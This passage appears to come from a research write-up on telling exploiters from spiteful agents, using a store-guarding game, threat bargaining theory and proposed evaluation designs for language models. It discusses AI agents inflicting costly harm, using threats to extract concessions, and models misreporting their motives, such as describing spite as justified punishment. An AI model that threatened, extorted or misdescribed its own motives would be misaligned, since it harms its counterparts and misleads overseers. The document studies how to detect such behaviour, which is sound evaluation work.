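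If the partners are human strangers, a tester might therefore assume a spite weight of zero for most of them and up to about 0.25 for perhaps one in ten. If the agent is richer than its partners or they have reason to fear it, the tester should assume that a weight of 0.25 is common and also try values up to 0.5. For a program trained to beat the agent one-on-one, the tester should use a weight of 1. For a program that follows a hostile user's instructions, no experiment supports any upper limit.

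The most useful new measurement would be a one-sided game in which each participant faces a list of prices from zero to well above 1, with equal incomes and one choice carried out at random. The experimenter should also vary the amount of damage separately from its cost. In the model that Jeon and Mago use to organise their survey, people may enjoy the act of destruction itself, by an amount α, as well as each unit of damage, by an amount β. Leaving aside envy and retaliation, a person destroys h units at a total cost of c if

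α + βh > c.

If α is zero, β is the spite weight. If β is zero, the person will spend up to α to do any amount of damage, however small, so a harm budget describes them better. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using an experiment with only one price and one amount of damage.

The same game would work for language models if the experimenter adds checks for error. One check is to include an option that reduces the model's points and harms nobody. If the model chooses this option as often as the harmful one, its harmful choices probably come from misunderstanding the game. Another check is to reword the instructions and swap the order of the options. The points also have to be useful to the model, for example by determining how much computing time it has left for its task, because otherwise it gives up nothing by losing them.

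## When harm is a means to gain

The laboratory experiments on costly harm were designed to remove every reason for destroying money except the wish to destroy it. Outside the laboratory, a partner can often use damage, or the prospect of it, to make the agent give something up. If the partner burns down a store and the owner then dismisses the guard as a result, the partner may gain more from the fire than it loses. The partner is then an exploiter, although anyone who saw only the fire would think the partner was a spiteful adversary.

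### A threat that never has to be carried out

Suppose the players in the running example meet repeatedly and can see earlier rounds. The partner plays Take as long as the agent plays Open, and plays Wreck for two rounds each time the agent plays Guarded.

If the agent posts the guard once, it gets 3 in that round. The partner wrecks the store in the next two rounds. The agent's best response is to play Open and get 1 each round, since guarding would earn 0 and prolong the wrecking. Over the three rounds, the agent earns at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, compared with 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for leaving the store open. An agent that knows the partner's policy therefore never posts the guard, and gets 2 a round while the partner gets 5.

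If the players meet only once, the agent expects 3 and the partner 3.5 in equilibrium. In repeated play, the threat of Wreck lowers the agent's payoff by 1 a round and raises the partner's by 1.5, yet a record of the game would contain only Open and Take. A tester who deleted Wreck from the table because no partner seems to use it would remove the reason for the agent's low payoff. Without Wreck, the agent could guard the store and be sure of 3.

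Sometimes the partner has to do actual damage before the agent gives in. Suppose the agent begins by guarding the store but opens it for good after two fires. A partner that always shares gets 3 a round. A partner that wrecks the store twice gets only 1 in each of those rounds, so it gives up 4 in total, but it then earns 5 a round by taking. It recovers its loss after two rounds of taking and is ahead from the third. An exploiter would therefore burn the store down twice. If the agent were going to guard the store forever, the fires would achieve nothing and the exploiter would share.

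### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if carrying it out is the partner's best choice when the time comes. A threat to wreck is not credible in a single round, because wrecking leaves the partner 5 worse off against an open store and 2 worse off against a guarded one. Nor is it credible in a repeated game if both players know which round is the last. The partner has no reason to wreck in the last round, so both play the one-shot equilibrium there regardless of what happened before. The partner therefore has no reason to wreck in the round before it either, and the same argument applies back to the first round.

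If no round is known to be the last, the answer depends on the probability w that another round will follow. Suppose that if the partner ever fails to punish, both players go back to the one-shot equilibrium for good. When a punishment is due and the agent has returned to Open, the partner can wreck twice and then earn 5 a round. Or it can take 5 immediately and expect 3.5 a round afterwards. Wrecking is at least as good if

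5w²/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + 3.5w/(1 − w),

which is true when w is at least about 0.86. The game then lasts about seven rounds or more on average. The agent has reason to comply with the threat at any w above about 0.62.

A partner can also make a threat credible by limiting its own choices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. Reputation can have the same effect. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen, because backing down would weaken its position in later cases.

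Such commitments can fail even when nobody wants to do harm. In another of Schelling's examples, two bargainers commit themselves by letter, and each signs before the other's letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible demands, and both lose the sale.

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon describes an influential position from the 1950s that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that seriously threatening one could still be rational. On this view, a policy can be rational as a whole even if it prescribes a move that would be irrational by itself.

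### Punishment that protects cooperation

The agent can use punishment too. Suppose it plays Open while the partner shares, and answers each use of Take with two rounds of Guarded. A partner that takes once gets 5, and then at most 3 in each of the next two rounds. It does better to share, because sharing earns 12 over the three rounds and taking earns at most 11.

When the agent punishes a partner that has gone back to sharing, it lowers both players' payoffs by 1 a round. It does this to protect an arrangement that gives both players 4, but an observer who saw only the punishment rounds might conclude that the agent had a spite weight of at least 1.

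Game theorists have proved several "folk theorems" about which outcomes punishment can support. Roughly, if the players are patient and the game has no known end, they can sustain any jointly possible average payoffs that give each player more than its security value. In the running example, the security values are 1 for the agent and 3 for the partner, so the players can sustain either sharing (4 each) or extortion (2 for the agent and 5 for the partner). Predicting which of the two will occur requires a theory of bargaining.

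### Choosing threats before bargaining

John Nash, who had already proposed a solution for bargaining with a fixed outcome in case of disagreement, extended it to players who choose their threats. The model of Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, has two stages, which Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restate as follows. Each player first chooses a threat, which may be a mixed policy. Together the threats determine the disagreement payoffs, d₁ for the agent and d₂ for the partner. The players then receive the possible payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise

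(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If the players can pay each other money at a fixed rate, this rule divides the gains from agreement equally. If S is the highest total payoff available, the agent receives (S + d₁ − d₂)/2 and the partner receives (S − d₁ + d₂)/2, so the partner chooses its threat to make d₂ − d₁ as large as possible. It doesn't matter how much the partner would lose if the talks failed, as long as the agent would lose more. So a purely self-interested bargainer chooses its threats exactly as a partner with a spite weight of 1 chooses its moves.

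Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show how to calculate the result by splitting the game in two. One part gives both players the average of their payoffs, so their interests in it are identical. The other is a zero-sum game in which each player gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes, every two-player game can be split in this way, and in only one way. In the running example, the common part comes first in each cell and the agent's competitive part second:

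| Agent's policy | Partner plays Share | Partner plays Take | Partner plays Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 4, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Guarded | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

The agent's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the partner's is the first minus the second. Wrecking an open store leaves the partner with a lower payoff than the agent, while wrecking a guarded one leaves the partner with a higher payoff.

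The highest common payoff is 4, from Open and Share. In the competitive part, the agent does best to guard two-thirds of the time, and the partner does best to wreck two-thirds of the time and take otherwise, which gives the agent an average payoff of −1/6. In the solution, the players choose Open and Share and the agent transfers 1/6 to the partner, leaving the agent with about 3.83 and the partner with about 4.17. If they carried out their threats instead, they would average about 1.11 and 1.44.

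Without Wreck, the agent could hold the competitive part at 0 by guarding, and would pay nothing. The ability to burn the store down is therefore worth 1/6 to the partner, even though the store never burns. This agrees with one of the principles Kalai and Kalai use to derive their solution, that removing one of a player's actions can never improve that player's position.

In their own example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. One seller earns $1 per hot dog and the other $2. They earn the most in total, $240, if the low earner goes to the airport and the high earner to the beach. If they can't agree, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. The high earner therefore pays the low earner $55 to stay at the airport, and they end up with $145 and $95. The low earner's threat to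 go to the beach is credible even if they never meet again, because each seller earns more at the beach than at the airport even when the other is there.

The solution changes if the players cannot pay each other. In the running example, the partner can then gain at the agent's expense only by taking, and the agent loses 2 for each unit the partner gains. If the agent threatens to guard, none of the partner's threats is strong enough to force such a wasteful concession, and Nash's solution gives each player 4.

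Nash assumes that players will carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce replace his model with a repeated game in which the players act, make demands and can sign binding contracts. They add a small chance that either player is a type that follows a fixed rule, such as never lowering its demand. As this chance shrinks towards zero, a self-interested player can secure almost its Nash payoff by imitating a stubborn type that demands its Nash share in every round, accepts nothing less, and carries out its Nash threat until the other side gives in. Abreu and Pearce's later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, describes enforcing threats as much less of a problem in this repeated setting.

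Their result means that a store owner who could sign contracts need not accept extortion. The owner could guard the store and refuse every offer except permanent sharing. Without contracts, the folk theorems still apply and extortion remains possible. With more than two players, each can threaten several others at once. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a foundation for a solution that takes such threats into account.

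### Judging whole policies

A partner with a spite weight of 1 that considers each round separately takes from an open store and wrecks a guarded one. The self-interested partner described at the start of this section does almost the same, except after the agent removes the guard. The spiteful partner then goes straight back to taking, while the self-interested one keeps wrecking the open store until its punishment is over. It gives up 5 each time, so it sacrifices more to harm the agent than the spiteful partner does.

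Whether a partner is an exploiter or a spiteful adversary therefore depends on its whole policy and the total payoffs. An exploiter's policy earns it the highest total it could get from this agent, and a spiteful adversary's policy leaves the agent with the lowest total. A harm budget should likewise apply to the total. If the game went on long enough, the partner that burned the store down twice to get rid of the guard gave up nothing overall, but a tester who stopped recording after the second fire would calculate that the partner had given up 4.

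Totals also depend on what the agent would have done otherwise, which the partner may have misjudged. If the partner expected the owner to give in and the owner never did, the partner's total is lower than it could have been, but the partner was still aiming for profit.

Exploiters also have a reason to look spiteful. An owner who believes that a partner enjoys burning guarded stores may leave the store open, which earns the partner 5. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Abreu and Pearce mention a related difficulty in games without contracts, where a player may refuse a stubborn opponent's terms for fear that the opponent is a "vindictive type" who will punish even a player who complies. Schelling warns that "an observer can seldom distinguish with confidence"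 between deliberate, intuitive and accidental use of the bargaining tactics he lists.

### Separating the two by experiment

An evaluator can learn more by changing the game than by only watching it. The table gives the predicted replies of three partners that understand the conditions and know whether the store will be guarded. The partner with a spite weight of 1 considers each round separately.

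| Condition | Exploiter | Spite weight of 1 | Spiteful adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round, store guarded | Share | Wreck | Wreck |
| Last round, store open | Take | Take | Wreck |
| Store guarded, owner learns of any damage only after the game | Share | Wreck | Wreck |
| Store guarded, wrecking costs 4 instead of 2, owner would give in after two fires, many rounds left | Wreck | Share | Wreck |
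| Owner has stopped guarding for good | Take | Take | Wreck |
| Owner will guard forever | Share | Wreck | Wreck |

**Removing later rounds.** If the partner knows that a round is the last, harming the agent in that round can't win a concession from it. The harm may still win concessions from other agents who hear about it, as with Schelling's insurance company, so the evaluator has to remove the audience as well as the later rounds. Even then, a program trained only on long games might still punish because it learned to do so there, and a partner that committed itself earlier might have to carry out its threat. If the harm stops, the partner may still be mildly spiteful, since a spite weight below 2/3 is too low to make it wreck a guarded store.

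**Hiding the harm.** A threat works only if the victim notices the damage and can connect it with its own behaviour. Schelling makes a similar point about reputation, which binds a bargainer only if others can learn both the demand and the outcome. In laboratory experiments, people destroyed more when they could hide it, the opposite of what one would expect if they were making threats. But hiding the harm also removes the fear of retaliation, so a self-interested partner that profits from damaging a rival would do more of it too. The evaluator should conceal the damage itself until the game is over, and not only who caused it, because an owner who sees that guarded stores burn down may dismiss the guard without knowing who lit the fires.

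**Raising the sacrifice.** As harm requires a partner to give up more of its own payoff, every partner except a spiteful adversary eventually stops, so stopping doesn't identify the motive. It helps to measure how the most a partner will give up changes with the length of the game. Suppose again that two fires would make the owner open the store for good, with n rounds left afterwards. An exploiter gains 2 in each of those rounds, so it will give up as much as n for each fire. A partner with a spite weight of 1 that looks only at the current round will give up as much as 3, the owner's loss from each fire, whatever n is. The evaluator should therefore vary the required sacrifice and the number of rounds separately. A partner that misjudges how soon the owner will give in could still mislead the evaluator.

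**Conceding, or refusing to concede.** If the owner removes the guard for good, an exploiter stops wrecking once any punishment already under way has ended, while a spiteful adversary continues. But every partner with a spite weight between 2/3 and 5 also stops, because it prefers taking from an open store to burning it. Continued harm is ambiguous too, since the partner may be holding out for a larger concession. The test has another drawback outside the laboratory, because giving in teaches the partner that threats work.

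The owner can tell more of these partners apart by refusing to concede. An exploiter that is sure the owner will guard forever has no reason to accept 1 when it could share and get 3, while a partner with a spite weight above 2/3 keeps wrecking. But an exploiter may hold out for a while, hoping the owner will give in. Abreu and Pearce summarise an earlier bargaining model by Abreu and Gul in which agreement usually comes almost at once if stubborn players are rare enough. A long series of fires would therefore be some evidence against an ordinary bargaining motive, provided both sides think the other is probably not stubborn.

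The clearest test combines several of these conditions. The game has one round, the store is guarded, and nobody will discover any damage until everyone has left. If an agent still causes damage, the reason must be spite, an earlier commitment, habit or error.

### Tests on language models

Some recent experiments on language models include one or two of these conditions. The bystander experiment in *Outraged AI* nearly removes the prospect of future interaction. Each participant completed 60 trials, covering six ways of dividing the money at ten prices, and was told that each trial involved new, unrelated players. Unless the model ignores this, its punishment can't be a bargaining tactic, though it may still be a response to unfairness.

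Players in repeated games can use harm as a threat. In the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the fines a model received in one round had almost no correlation with those it handed out in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), so the fines don't look like retaliation. They didn't work as a threat either, since contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens when fines were allowed. In the human study that the experiment copied, allowing fines raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. A self-interested player that understood how the models responded would not have paid for the fines, although one that wrongly expected them to work might have.

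The wording of a test can also suggest a motive to the model. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gave models the full history of contributions and punishments and told them to decide whether punishment was "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation". A model that punishes after reading this may be using punishment as a threat, or it may be following the prompt's suggestion. An evaluator who wants to know the model's own aim should describe the action and its effects without naming a purpose. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* came closer to this by presenting the same costly sanction under four different labels.

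Research on how agents respond to threats may provide better material for such tests. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents with a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent's owner values. Its scenarios, which include trade wars, online fraud and hostile negotiations, specify how much carrying out the threat would harm the target and the threatener. Some also make the threat especially credible or suggest that more threats will follow. The model under test is the target, but an evaluator could make it the threatener, let it decide whether to carry out the threat, and vary the same details one at a time.

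Asking a model why it did harm is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of four motives with ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, which answered as simulated respondents. If the bias named in the title carries over to a model's account of its own moves, a spiteful model would tend to describe its harm as justified punishment. The evaluator would learn more by telling the model that the game is over and seeing whether it still gives up some of its own payoff to do damage.
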